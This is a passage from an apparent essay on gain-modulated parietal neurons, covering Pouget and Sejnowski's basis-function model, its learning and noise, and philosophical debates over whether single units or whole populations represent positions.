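Units that add the two signals cannot do this. If each unit's activity has the form g(r) + h(e), where g and h can be any functions and can differ from unit to unit, then a weighted sum of the units has the form F(r) + G(e). It therefore fails for the same reason as the separate retinal and eye-position neurons considered earlier. The outputs for (0, 0) and (10, −10) should total 2 and those for (0, −10) and (10, 0) should total 0, but any function of the form F(r) + G(e) makes the two totals equal. So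 a neuron that responds to both retinal position and eye position can't necessarily help with the conversion.

The product units are unrealistic in that each has a nonzero gain at only one eye position, while most recorded gain fields rise in one direction. We can imitate this crudely with a step-shaped gain, which is 0 until the eyes reach a certain angle and 1 from there on. We write u(r, θ) for the unit that responds to retinal position r when the eyes are at angle θ or further right.

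Subtracting one such unit from another isolates a single angle. The unit u(0, 0) is active for a lamp at the centre of the retina when the eyes are at 0° or 10°, and u(0, 10) is active for the same lamp only when they are at 10°. The difference between them is 1 when the eyes are at 0° and 0 otherwise. The required output is then

output = u(10, −10) − u(10, 0) + u(0, 0) − u(0, 10) + u(−10, 10)

The minus signs stand for inhibitory connections. This output needs five units, compared with three when it was built from single-angle units, but the output for a lamp at the centre of the retina now needs only one. The unit u(0, −10) is active at all three eye positions, so it already has the right response.

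### Pouget and Sejnowski's model

Pouget and Sejnowski use the same idea with smooth functions. In their model, the activity of unit i is a bell-shaped function of retinal position multiplied by a sigmoid function of eye position:

hᵢ(r, e) = exp(−(r − rᵢ)² / 2σ²) × 1 / (1 + exp(−(e − eᵢ)/T))

Here rᵢ is the retinal position at which the unit responds most, and eᵢ is the eye position at which its gain reaches half its maximum. The width of the bell, σ, is 18° in every unit, and T, which sets the steepness of the sigmoid, is 8°. There are 11 values of rᵢ, from −60° to 60° in steps of 12°, and 11 values of eᵢ, from −40° to 40° in steps of 8°. There is one unit for each combination of rᵢ and eᵢ, which gives 121 units.

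An output unit takes a weighted sum of their activity:

output(r, e) = w₁h₁(r, e) + w₂h₂(r, e) + … + w₁₂₁h₁₂₁(r, e)

Pouget and Sejnowski trained one output unit to have a head-centred receptive field, a bell-shaped function of r + e, and another to have a retinotopic one, a bell-shaped function of r alone. Both functions peaked at 0° and had a standard deviation of 18°. The 441 training examples paired each of 21 retinal positions between −40° and 40° with each of 21 eye positions between −20° and 20°. Training changed only the weights to the output units and stopped when the outputs were on average within 3% of the correct values. In their earlier conference paper, the criterion was 5% of the maximum output.

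The retinotopic and head-centred outputs used the same 121 hidden units, with different weights. Pouget and Sejnowski argue that both outputs take the same operation, a single weighted sum, so neither reference frame is privileged in the population, even though every hidden unit has a retinotopic receptive field.

The retinotopic output may still be easier to obtain than the head-centred one. Units whose sigmoids have their midpoint at −40° vary in gain only between 0.92 and 1 over the trained range of eye positions, so an output unit can get a nearly correct retinotopic response from them alone. A head-centred response requires subtracting some units' responses from others'. Two units with the same retinal peak and sigmoids 8° apart differ by at most 0.24, at an eye position midway between their midpoints. The difference, plotted against eye position, is a bump about 29° wide at half its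 height. That is narrow enough to help build a head-centred bell 42° wide at half height, the size that Pouget and Sejnowski chose, but poorly suited to building a much narrower one.

The simulation is a fairly easy test, because it has one spatial dimension and noiseless units, and Pouget and Sejnowski seem to have measured the error on the training examples. It does show, however, that the units don't need single-angle gains like those in the nine-case example. The gain doesn't have to level off either. In a second set of simulations, Pouget and Sejnowski got identical results when they replaced the sigmoid with a gain that was zero up to a threshold and then rose linearly.

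### Which units qualify

Pouget and Sejnowski say the units must meet two conditions to form a basis. The responses to retinal and eye position must interact nonlinearly, and each unit's receptive field and gain field must be nonlinear functions of position. They add that meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee a basis, although a very large number of functions that meet them do form one.

Units with exactly linear gains fail on the nine cases, just as units that simply add the signals do, even if the gain multiplies a good receptive field. Suppose the lamp stays at the centre of the retina, so that only the gains vary. Each unit's response is then a straight-line function of eye position, and so is any weighted sum of the units. The middle row of the table requires outputs of 0, 1 and 0 as the eyes move from −10° to 0° to 10°, but a straight line that is 0 at both ends is also 0 in the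 middle. If parietal gain fields were perfect planes, a linear readout of them could not produce a bell-shaped head-centred receptive field.

Pouget and Sejnowski use a test for completeness to show that products of suitable functions are enough to form a complete basis. A basis is complete if its approximations can be made as close as desired. Two functions are orthogonal if their product, summed over all inputs, is zero. A set of functions passes the test if the only function orthogonal to every member is zero everywhere.

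Suppose the bells are complete for functions of retinal position r, and the sigmoids are complete for functions of eye position e. Suppose also that some function f(r, e) is orthogonal to every product of a bell and a sigmoid. Multiplying f by any bell and summing over all retinal positions gives a function of eye position alone. This function is orthogonal to every sigmoid, so it is zero at every eye position. At each eye position, f is therefore orthogonal to every bell, so f is zero there too. Since only the zero function is orthogonal to every product, the products are complete. The argument requires every bell to be paired with every sigmoid, so it doesn't guarantee completeness for a population that lacks some of the combinations.

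Sums of a function of r and a function of e also cannot serve as a basis for all functions of r and e. Over a symmetrical range of positions, the function r × e is orthogonal to every function of r alone and every function of e alone, because its positive and negative values cancel. It is therefore orthogonal to all their sums, and since it is not zero, none of them can approximate it well. Pouget and Sejnowski make the same point in their appendix with a different example, but they add that any function would work if it changes sign when both r and e change sign. That is too broad, since r itself meets this condition and a sum can reproduce it.

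Whether parietal neurons meet the conditions is an empirical question. Pouget and Sejnowski note that researchers had fully mapped the receptive fields of only seven cells at several eye positions, and that multiplication best described how all seven combined the signals. For a larger group, they relied on Andersen and Zipser's comparison of background and visual activity, and concluded that at least 71% of the neurons combined the signals nonlinearly. They left open the remaining 29%, which appear to be neurons whose background activity and visual response rose and fell together. But if a neuron simply added the signals, its visual response would stay constant across eye positions after the background was subtracted, so these neurons don't seem to fit simple addition either.

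The evidence that gain fields are nonlinear is weaker. Pouget and Sejnowski fitted planes to the gain fields of 174 neurons in area 7a and calculated how far the eyes would have to turn from straight ahead to silence each neuron. Many would fall silent within 40°, the normal range for saccades. Since a neuron can't fire at a negative rate, its gain field must bend at that point, and the simulations with straight-line gains show that this bend provides enough nonlinearity. But the recordings mostly stopped at about 20°, and the calculation assumes that each plane continues unchanged beyond that angle. Many other neurons would not fall silent until the eyes had turned more than 80°. These could have linear gain fields, or sigmoid ones close to levelling off at the top.

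### Adding first, then bending

A unit can also meet the first condition by adding its inputs, as long as it then applies a nonlinear function to the sum. In the nine cases, suppose unit A fires when r + e is at least 0 and unit B fires when r + e is at least 10. Then A − B is 1 when r + e = 0 and 0 in every other case, so two units with weights of 1 and −1 can replace the three product units.

Each unit adds its inputs and then applies a threshold, so its response to r depends on e. A sigmoid works much like a threshold, and at its low end it nearly multiplies, as the previous section showed. Pouget and Sejnowski cite Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), who proved that networks of this type with one hidden layer can approximate almost any function if they have enough hidden units. The hidden units of the Zipser–Andersen network are of this type. So neither the model nor the brain has to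 multiply exactly, though exact multiplication makes the mathematics easier.

Units A and B are enough for this task because it doesn't need the information they discard. They respond identically to (0, 0) and (10, −10), so no later unit, linear or nonlinear, could use them to signal whether the lamp is at the centre of the retina. The nine product units keep every case separate, so they can support any output. Pouget and Sejnowski contrast their model with the Zipser–Andersen network in the same way. Back-propagation shapes hidden units to suit the outputs used in training, whereas a general basis doesn't depend on which outputs will use it.

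The extra variable can also be context rather than posture. *Context-dependent selection of visuomotor maps* uses gain modulation by context to explain how an animal can react to the same stimulus in very different ways on different occasions. Suppose one set of units has a gain of 1 in context X and 0 in context Y, and another set has the reverse. The output in each context then depends only on the weights from the active set, so the same retinal stimulus can lead to a different response without any change in the weights.

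### The cost in units

A general basis requires many units. With 11 functions for each variable and a unit for every combination, each additional variable multiplies the total by 11.

| Variables | Number of units |
|---|---|
| Horizontal retinal and eye position | 11² = 121 |
| The same, with vertical positions | 11⁴ = 14,641 |
| The same, with horizontal and vertical head position | 11⁶ = 1,771,561 |
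| The same, with two angles for the arm | 11⁸ = 214,358,881 |

This exponential growth is often called the curse of dimensionality. One of Andersen and Zipser's simulations used nine hidden units for two dimensions of retinal position and two of eye position, while a general basis at this density would use 14,641. This comparison overstates the difference because the simulated network's output could have been computed without hidden units, but the difference would be large in any case.

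Pouget and Sejnowski suggest several ways for a brain to save neurons. It could leave out combinations that no later stage uses. It could also treat some variables together. They see a sign of this in the finding that eye and head gain fields often slope the same way. If the neurons depend only on the sum of the two angles, the number of units in the third row of the table falls back to 14,641. Later stages can then no longer distinguish a turn of the eyes from an equal turn of the head, but Pouget and Sejnowski infer that they don't need to. Finally, the cortex could divide the work among several modules, each a basis for two or three reference frames.

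Each of these reductions makes the population less general. A real parietal area may therefore lie between the 121-unit model and a network shaped by one task, but the recordings described so far don't show where.

### Learning the weights

The basis-function model makes learning easier, because only the weights to the output units have to change. Pouget and Sejnowski used the delta rule. After each example, every weight changes by

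Δwᵢ = η × (correct output − actual output) × hᵢ

where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If the output is too low, the rule strengthens the connections from active units, and if it is too high, it weakens them. The squared error has no false minima in which this process could get stuck, since the output is a linear function of the weights. Pouget and Sejnowski used the rule to find suitable weights and did not claim that the brain uses it.

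The rule still needs a signal that specifies the correct output. In *Transfer of coded information from sensory to motor networks*, Salinas and Abbott (1995) ask how sensory and motor neurons could become connected so that activity for a target produces a movement to the target's location. According to Pouget and Sejnowski, Salinas and Abbott showed that a simpler rule based on correlations is enough. Such a rule strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together.

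In the nine-case example, suppose another signal activates the output unit whenever the lamp is straight ahead of the head, perhaps because the animal is touching the lamp. Three product units are active on those occasions, one at a time. If the three cases are equally common, a correlation rule gives those units equal weights and leaves the other six at zero, which is the solution we found by hand. With overlapping bell-shaped units, a simple version of the rule would also strengthen connections from neighbouring units, making the output unit's receptive field broader than intended. The delta rule avoids this by correcting the errors that remain.

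### Noise and recurrent connections

Neurons fire somewhat differently each time the same stimulus appears, and a weighted sum of their responses carries this noise into the output. If each unit in the nine-case example has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the output noise is 0.2 times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This is about 0.35 for the three single-angle units and 0.45 for the five step-gain units.

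Smooth sigmoids make this worse. Subtracting two neighbouring units in Pouget and Sejnowski's model leaves a difference of at most 0.24, while the noise in the difference is about 1.4 times that of either unit. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore almost six times lower than that of a single unit at full activity. An output unit can recover some of the loss by averaging over many units, if their noise is independent. But weights that work perfectly in a noiseless simulation could still work poorly in a brain.

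Deneve, Latham and Pouget (2001), in *Efficient computation and cue integration with noisy population codes*, dealt with this by using two-way connections between a middle layer of basis-function units and separate layers for retinal, eye and head-centred position. Each layer that has an input starts with a noisy hump of activity. The layers then repeatedly adjust one another until the activity settles into smooth humps whose positions agree, so that the head-centred position equals the sum of the retinal and eye positions. The humps' final positions are close to the best estimates that the noisy inputs allow.

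Because the connections run both ways, the network has no fixed inputs or outputs. Given retinal and eye position, it computes head-centred position. Given retinal and head-centred position (from a sound, for instance), it computes eye position. If all three are available, it combines them and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. Renart and van Rossum (2012) cite an earlier network by the same three researchers as a neurally plausible way to read out a population. The basis-function units still combine retinal and eye position nonlinearly, as in the one-way model, but their activity now also depends on feedback from the stages they drive.

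### Where gain fields come from, and how precise they are

Pouget and Sejnowski built gain fields into their units by hand, but they thought such units could develop largely without supervision, because a general basis doesn't depend on which outputs will use it. Later, *A Modeling Study of the Emergence of Eye Position Gain Fields* described a hardwired network and a self-organising one in which both peaked and monotonic gain fields emerge. Andersen and Zipser's hidden units lacked the peaked type. Peaked gain fields are compatible with the basis-function account, and Pouget and Sejnowski say they might be just as useful as the others. The single-angle units in the nine-case example are an extreme version of peaked fields.

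Other models concern the next step, how head-centred neurons develop from gain-modulated ones without a teacher. In *Spatial coordinate transforms linking the allocentric hippocampal and egocentric parietal primate brain*, Rolls (2020) worries that gain modulation is imprecise and that the errors accumulate over successive conversions. He proposes adding a "trace" learning rule, which changes a neuron's connections according to its recent activity as well as its current input. When someone looks around a room with their head still, the lamp's retinal position and the eye position keep changing, but the lamp's head-centred position stays the same. A neuron that links inputs occurring close together in time can therefore learn which combinations of r and e belong to the same head-centred position. Rolls credits earlier researchers with some progress in applying this principle to head-centred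 neurons, the subject of *Self-organising coordinate transformation with peaked and monotonic gain modulation*.

Rolls tested his proposal in a network with three layers of 1,024 units. The layers accounted in turn for eye position, head direction and the viewer's place, so that units in the last layer could respond to a location in the room wherever the viewer stood. He measured how much information the most selective units carried about which of seven locations was in view, out of a possible 2.81 bits. Units trained with the trace rule carried 2.42 bits on average, units trained without it 1.6, and untrained units 1.56.

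On these figures, gain modulation without the trace rule was barely better than no training. But Rolls uses the term "gain modulation" for a different operation from Pouget and Sejnowski's. Their model scales each unit's response, while Rolls's simulation shifts the whole pattern of activity across the layer by an amount that depends on eye position, and this shift already performs much of the conversion. Rolls's network also learned without being given the correct location, whereas Pouget and Sejnowski trained their output weights on correct answers. The low figure therefore reflects how hard it is to learn three successive conversions without supervision, and it doesn't measure how precisely a linear readout can use multiplicative gain fields.

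## The view that each unit represents a conjunction

The conjunction view is the closest of the three to how experimenters characterise gain-modulated neurons. Experimenters vary the stimulus position and gaze direction, and note which combination makes the neuron fire most.

### The argument for the view

Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, argue that neuroscientists observe and manipulate representations in the laboratory, rather than merely positing them to explain behaviour. They give three criteria for a sensory representation. The signal must carry information about something outside the system, a range of similar signals must map systematically onto a range of similar external states, and the system must use the signals to guide behaviour. In their sense, a signal carries information about a condition if the condition is more probable given the signal.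 Their full definition adds that producing such signals must be a function of the system, which allows for misrepresentation, as when a signal for a small dark spot moving left occurs while the spot is moving up.

Applied to a parietal neuron, the argument goes as follows:

1. Strong firing makes it more probable that a stimulus is at a certain place on the retina while the eyes point in a certain direction.
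2. The firing rate varies systematically with both retinal position and eye position.
3. Evolution or learning shaped the neuron to respond in this way.
4. Later stages use its activity to guide movements of the eyes or hand.
5. Activity that meets these conditions represents what it carries information about.
6. Therefore, strong firing represents that a stimulus is at that place on the retina and the eyes are pointing in that direction.

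Thomson and Piccinini don't draw this conclusion themselves. They say in a footnote that they will not discuss the neural representation of space. They seem to leave it out for brevity, and nothing in their criteria excludes it, so extending those criteria to it is reasonable.

The recordings from areas 7a and LIP support premises 1 and 2. Premise 4 requires a different kind of evidence, which Thomson and Piccinini illustrate with MT, a visual area whose neurons respond to motion. In experiments they cite, electrically stimulating one site in MT biased monkeys towards reporting motion in the direction preferred by neurons at that site. Chemically inactivating MT severely impaired the monkeys' judgements of motion but not their other visual discriminations. The electrode excites many similar neurons at once, so even this evidence shows only that the activity of a cluster guides behaviour,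 whereas the conjunction view requires this of each neuron.

A more basic problem with premise 5 is that a signal carries information about many things. Take the unit from Pouget and Sejnowski's model whose retinal peak and gain midpoint are both at 0°. Suppose the lamp is at either 0° or 40° on the retina, the eyes point 20° left or 20° right, and the four combinations are equally likely. The unit fires at 92% of its maximum when the lamp is at 0° and the eyes point right, and at less than 8% in the other three cases. Strong firing therefore raises the probability of that combination from 1/4 to nearly 1.

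But strong firing also raises the probability of three other things from a half to nearly 1: that the lamp is at the centre of the retina, that the eyes point right, and that the lamp is 20° to the right of the head (which is true in two of the four cases, because 0 + 20 and 40 − 20 both equal 20). The argument would work just as well with any of these as the content, so we need another reason to favour the conjunction.

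### What a nonlinear combination adds

Research on mixed selectivity, a single neuron's dependence on several variables at once, offers a reason to think that the neuron represents the conjunction of the lamp's retinal position and the direction of the eyes. One might instead say that it represents the two separately. Thomson and Piccinini accept that a single area can represent several features, such as depth and motion in MT.

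Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, call a neuron's mixed selectivity linear if its firing is a weighted sum of its responses to each variable, and nonlinear otherwise. They give the combination of retinal location and eye position as an example of mixed selectivity that can help in reaching for an object. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, suggest that the gain field can be thought of as nonlinear mixed selectivity because it is a multiplicative interaction.

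Suppose a linear neuron fires 10 impulses a second for the lamp alone, 10 for the eye position alone and 20 for both. When both conditions hold, we can attribute half of its response to each, and nothing in its firing is specific to the combination. Suppose another neuron fires 20 impulses a second when both conditions hold and none when only one does. We can't divide its response in this way, so describing it as a response to the combination seems natural. Tye and colleagues illustrate nonlinear mixed selectivity with a neuron like this, which becomes active only when both inputs are present.

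But nonlinear mixed selectivity covers much more than conjunctions. Tye and colleagues imagine a mouse that finds a banana and a strawberry, and should eat only the fruit it has smelled on another mouse's breath. A linear readout can't detect whether the fruit matches the smell if each neuron responds to only one of them, for the same reason that sums failed in the nine-case example. Adding one nonlinear neuron makes this possible. The one in their example is silent when the fruit and the smell are both strawberry and fires equally in the other three cases. If it represents a condition, the obvious candidate is "not both strawberry", the negation of a conjunction.

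The classification also depends on which variables the researcher chooses. Tye and colleagues point out that a neuron that responds to written and spoken praise has mixed selectivity for the two kinds of praise but may have pure selectivity for praise in general. Vaccari and colleagues warn that the term "feature" can be vague. Position has x and y components, yet researchers tend to call a neuron selective if it encodes position and mixed if it encodes position and context.

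A neuron with a bell-shaped receptive field that stays fixed to the head has nonlinear mixed selectivity for retinal and eye position, because its response is a bell-shaped function of their sum, r + e. The same neuron has pure selectivity for head-centred position, and few people would conclude that it represents a conjunction of retinal and eye position. Mixed selectivity therefore shows that a unit's response depends on the combination of the two variables, but not that the unit represents that combination.

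### One firing rate, many situations

The word "and" suggests a logical AND, which is true only if both conditions hold. The units in the nine-case example worked like this because each factor was either 0 or 1. The model unit considered above instead multiplies two graded factors, a bell-shaped retinal factor and a sigmoid gain, with the same width and steepness as before.

With the lamp at the centre of the retina and the eyes straight ahead, the retinal factor is 1 and the gain is 0.5, so the unit fires at half its maximum. Moving the lamp 18° to the right on the retina reduces the retinal factor to 0.61. Turning the eyes about 12.4° to the right then raises the gain to 0.82, which brings the response back to 0.5. A better match on one condition makes up for a worse match on the other, which can't happen with a logical AND. The product resembles an AND only at the extremes, since the response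 is close to zero whenever either factor is.

Many other combinations give the same response.

| Retinal position r | Eye position e | Retinal factor | Gain | Response | Head-centred position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0° |
| 10° | 2.7° | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 12.7° |
| 18° | 12.4° | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 30.4° |
| −18° | 12.4° | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.50 | −5.6° |
| −20° | 20.3° | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.3° |

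These pairs lie on a continuous curve. Even if the eyes stay within 20° of straight ahead, the curve covers head-centred positions from about −8° to 40°. Every rate between zero and the maximum has a similar curve, so a single rate never determines both retinal and eye position.

A single gain-modulated unit does not clearly meet Thomson and Piccinini's second criterion, a systematic mapping. Similar combinations of lamp and eye position produce similar rates, but so can very different combinations. Thomson and Piccinini's examples of systematic mappings are mostly maps across many neurons, such as the map of the visual field in V1.

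A unit could also compute a graded AND by responding with the smaller of its two factors instead of their product, so that a good match on one condition could not make up for a poor match on the other. That unit would distinguish the pair (0°, 0°) from (18°, 12.4°), responding at 0.50 to the first and 0.61 to the second. But it would respond at 0.61 to a lamp at 18° whenever the eyes pointed more than about 3.5° to the right. The ambiguity comes from reducing two variables to one number, and a different combination rule only changes which situations the unit confuses.

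### The disjunction problem

Philosophers call a more general form of this difficulty the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the name to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor. The fuel gauge with the stuck float was one example. In another, a mental state usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but sometimes when she sees a fox in poor light. If its content is whatever causes it, the state means "dog or fox", and she makes no mistake when a fox causes it.

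One proposal is that a state represents only what causes it under normal conditions. In good light and at a reasonable distance, foxes don't cause the state, so it means "dog". This doesn't help with the gain-modulated unit, because (0°, 0°) and (18°, 12.4°) are both ordinary situations that can occur in perfect light without any mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* make a similar point about a person who thinks of a dog because someone asks what kind of animal is called Fido. She has made no error, but a causal theory still has to explain why her thought is about a dog rather than the question.

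The table lists five candidates for what the unit represents when it fires at half its maximum, and shows how each applies to the two situations.

| Candidate content | Lamp at 0°, eyes at 0° | Lamp at 18°, eyes at 12.4° |
|---|---|---|
| Peak conjunction: the lamp is at the centre of the retina and the eyes are far to the right | False | False |
| Disjunction: the lamp and eyes are in one of the combinations on the half-maximum curve | True | True |
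| Graded likelihood: some combinations fit this rate better than others | Fits well | Fits equally well |
| Head-centred position tuned by gaze: the lamp is far to the right of the head and the eyes point straight at it | False | False |
| Retinal position alone: the lamp is at the centre of the retina | True | False |

People who describe such a unit usually have the peak conjunction in mind, but on that reading most of the unit's activity is false. The gain reaches 99% of its maximum only when the eyes are about 37° to the right, near the end of their normal range, so the unit would misrepresent the situation whenever it fired at any of the more usual eye positions. We could say that a lower rate represents a weaker condition, but we would then need to specify that condition.

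The disjunction avoids this result and can still be false, for instance if a faulty eye-position signal produces the half-maximum rate in a situation that is not on the curve. But Thomson and Piccinini's definition requires the signal to guide behaviour with respect to what it represents. The combinations on the curve put the lamp anywhere from slightly left of the nose to far right of it, and no single reach or eye movement suits them all. A definite pair of retinal and eye positions would be much more useful, because it also fixes the head-centred position and could guide either a reach or an eye movement.

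The head-centred candidate is harder to separate from the peak conjunction. When the eyes point 20° right, a lamp is at the centre of the retina if and only if it is 20° to the right of the head. "Retinal position 0° and eyes at 20°" and "head-centred position 20° and eyes at 20°" therefore describe the same situation, and no experiment could separate them. The retinal description is simpler because the unit's preferred retinal position stays the same when the eyes move, while its preferred head-centred position moves with them. But it isn't obvious that the description that is simpler for the experimenter is the one that captures what the neuron represents. In their conference paper, Pouget and Sejnowski call it arbitrary to say that such neurons encode head-centred position.

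On the last candidate, gaze changes how strongly the unit responds without being part of what it represents. The fixed retinal receptive field fits this view, as does Andersen and Mountcastle's finding that the gaze effect largely disappears when the monkey has no task. Area 7a also contains neurons that respond to eye position alone, and Pouget and Sejnowski think these probably supply the eye-position signal to the gain-modulated ones. However, a head-centred readout works only because the gain varies with eye position. If later stages depend on that variation, it is hard to treat gaze as merely a modulator and say that only the eye-position neurons represent it.

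### Treating the rate as evidence

A defender of the conjunction view can reply that the firing rate is inconclusive evidence about the lamp and the eyes. Suppose the unit's maximum rate is 40 impulses a second and a later stage counts its impulses for a quarter of a second. Suppose also that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, a common model of neural noise. The table gives the probability of counting exactly five impulses in four situations.

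| Lamp on retina | Eyes | Expected count | Probability of counting 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 5.0 | 0.175 |
| 18° | 12.4° | 5.0 | 0.175 |
| 0° | 20° | 9.2 | 0.054 |
| 36° | 0° | 0.7 | 0.0006 |

A count of five favours (0°, 0°) over (36°, 0°) by about 290 to 1, but doesn't favour (0°, 0°) over (18°, 12.4°). Ratios like these describe well what a later stage could learn from one unit, and they don't require a sharp boundary between the combinations that belong to the content and those that don't.

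To choose between combinations on the same curve, we would have to consider how common they are. If the monkey looks straight ahead three times as often as 12.4° to the right, and lamps are equally likely at the two retinal positions, then (0°, 0°) is three times as probable as the other combination. But if these probabilities determined what the neuron represented, a change in where the monkey usually looked would change what the neuron represented, even if the neuron itself stayed the same.

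Misrepresentation also becomes harder to explain. An unlucky count of five at (36°, 0°) would be misleading, but the probabilities in the table would still be correct. If those probabilities are the content, the count hasn't misrepresented anything. There would be an error only if the probabilities were wrong, perhaps because the neuron's inputs had changed.

Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, examine whether probabilities alone could determine content. On one theory, a signal represents whatever is most probable given the signal. This favours disjunctions, since "dog or fox" is always at least as probable as "dog". On a second theory, a signal represents whatever makes the signal most probable. This can select "dog" if dogs produce the signal more reliably than foxes, because the signal's probability given "dog or fox" is an average of its probabilities given each animal. But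 all the combinations on the half-maximum curve make a count of five equally probable, so the second theory cannot select one of them.

The second theory also tends to favour causes that are closer to the unit's firing. If eye position affects the unit only through an eye-position signal in the brain, then the state of that signal makes the unit's firing at least as probable as the position of the eyes does. The unit would then represent something about the signal instead of the eyes. This is an instance of what Roche and Sober call the distality problem. They tested eight purely probabilistic theories and 240 hybrids of them. Some could handle the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but none could handle both. Their result does not rule out theories that combine probabilities with something else, such as biological function.

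### Treating function as the selector

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, teleological theories all derive content from functions, which usually come from a history of selection. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make noise, because natural selection preserved hearts for their pumping. Learning can also confer functions. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's version, a state represents what evolution or learning recruited it to indicate, provided that they also recruited it to cause a movement.

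This rules out accidental causes. A blow to the head might make a parietal neuron fire, but presumably no animal has benefited from having neurons that respond to blows. But the combinations on an equal-response curve are not accidental. A neuron with this tuning has always responded equally to (0°, 0°) and (18°, 12.4°), and both responses may have contributed to successful movements. Selection also could not have favoured the peak conjunction over its head-centred equivalent, since the two conditions always occur together.

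Dretske's account of representation doesn't fit the conjunction view very well either. On this account, a system that represents a property goes into different states for different values of that property, as a fuel gauge's needle takes different positions for different amounts of fuel. A single firing rate can indicate one quantity in this way, but retinal position and eye position are two. This unit's rate instead follows the product of its retinal factor and its gain. "The product is 0.5" is a definite content that could be false, but it is hard to see why an animal would need to know that product for its own sake, when its movements depend on where the lamp is.

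*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* says that some of the most important objections to naturalistic theories of content still lack a satisfactory answer after thirty years, and gives special weight to the problem of indeterminate content. For gain-modulated units, part of the difficulty is that selection or learning may concern the output more than the units. In the Zipser–Andersen network, back-propagation changed the hidden units' weights only to reduce the error in head-centred position. We could say that this gave each hidden unit the function of indicating a combination of retinal and eye position, or that it gave each unit the function of helping to produce the right output, whatever the unit indicated. The training history fits both descriptions, but only the first gives the unit a conjunction as its content.

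## The view that only the population represents

A gain-modulated unit fires at the same rate in many situations, so it is hard to say what its firing represents. On the population view, the unit need not represent anything by itself, because the content belongs to the pattern of activity across many units.

### One frame or many

In their 1993 review, Andersen and colleagues write that locations in area 7a are "not represented explicitly at the single cell level". But anyone examining several neurons together could easily work out where a target was relative to the head, so they call the representation of head-centred space distributed. They contrast this with motor and premotor cortex, where single cells seem to code arm-centred directions explicitly. They also doubt that the brain needs cells with head-centred receptive fields, because a network with planar gain fields can learn to make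 eye movements using outputs that simply rise or fall with head-centred position.

Andersen and colleagues think the population represents space in one particular reference frame, whereas Pouget and Sejnowski think it encodes no single frame and makes several available. By 2002 Andersen was closer to Pouget and Sejnowski's position. He and Buneo deny that groups of parietal cells generally represent space in "a single, defined spatial reference frame", and describe the cells' code as independent of both sensory input and motor output. If that is right, "the lamp is 10° to the right of the head" describes the population's content no better than "the lamp is 10° to the right of the line of sight".

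### Letters and words

A unit could affect what a population represents without representing anything itself. In the same way, the letter m has no meaning of its own but contributes to the meaning of "lamp", since without it the word would be "lap".

The comparison fails in other respects. Words that contain an m share no common meaning, whereas a gain-modulated unit fires more when the lamp is near the unit's retinal peak, whatever the other units are doing. Replacing one letter can change a word's meaning completely ("lamp", "damp"), but a small change in one unit's firing rate usually moves the position decoded from a large population only slightly. Readers share conventions about what words mean, while neurons have only their connections. The comparison shows that the population view is coherent, but its defenders still have to explain why a unit's own relation to the lamp and the eyes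 doesn't give it content.

The best explanation is that other units resolve the unit's ambiguity. For example, two units in Pouget and Sejnowski's model can have the same gain field, centred on 0°, but different retinal peaks, with unit A's at 0° and unit B's at 12°.

| Retinal position | Eye position | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 18° | 12.4° | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| −18° | 12.4° | 0.50 | 0.21 |

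Unit A can't distinguish the three situations, but the pair can. The gain cancels when we divide B's response by A's, and the ratio depends only on retinal position:

r = 6 + 27 × ln(B/A)

Once we know r, we can work out the gain from A's response, and the gain gives the eye position e. Without noise, two units are therefore enough to determine r and e, and so the head-centred position.

But this calculation requires division and a logarithm. A weighted sum of A and B always equals the shared gain multiplied by some function of retinal position, so its receptive field stays on the same patch of retina wherever the eyes point. A and B together carry enough information to locate the lamp relative to the head, but no linear readout of them has a head-centred receptive field.

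### Defining content by a decoder

Chris Eliasmith and Charles Anderson (not the Andersen of the parietal recordings) define what a population represents partly by how one could decode it. According to University of Waterloo's *Principle 1*, an online summary of part of their framework, defining a neural representation takes both an encoding and a decoding. The encoding specifies how each neuron's activity aᵢ depends on a variable x, which can have several components, such as retinal and eye position. The decoding recovers an estimate of x from a weighted sum:

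estimate of x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

The weights dᵢ are the decoders, chosen to make the estimate as accurate as possible. A different set of decoders can estimate a function of x from the same activity. The University of Waterloo's *Principle 2* defines such a transformation in the same way as a representation, except with different decoders.

In the earlier example, only one of the nine product units is active at a time, so the output is that unit's weight. The table gives the weights of three units, labelled by their retinal and eye positions.

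| What the readout gives | Unit (10°, −10°) | Unit (0°, 0°) | Unit (10°, 10°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal position | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Eye position | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Head-centred position | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Is the lamp straight ahead of the head? | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row gives a different content to the same activity, so the content depends on the decoder. The population view is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which decoder determines the content.

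Whether a population misrepresents something also depends on which decoder we use. Eliasmith (2000) argues in *How Neurons Mean* that any theory of representation must be able to explain misrepresentation. Decoders seem to help, because a decoded position of 13° is false if the lamp is at 10°. But suppose a fault permanently shifts the eye-position signal by 5°. The original decoder now gives head-centred positions that are 5° off, while a decoder fitted after the fault gives correct ones. Accuracy alone would favour the new decoder. The brain's own connections could settle which decoder to use, if they still correspond to the old one.

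### Explicit and implicit content

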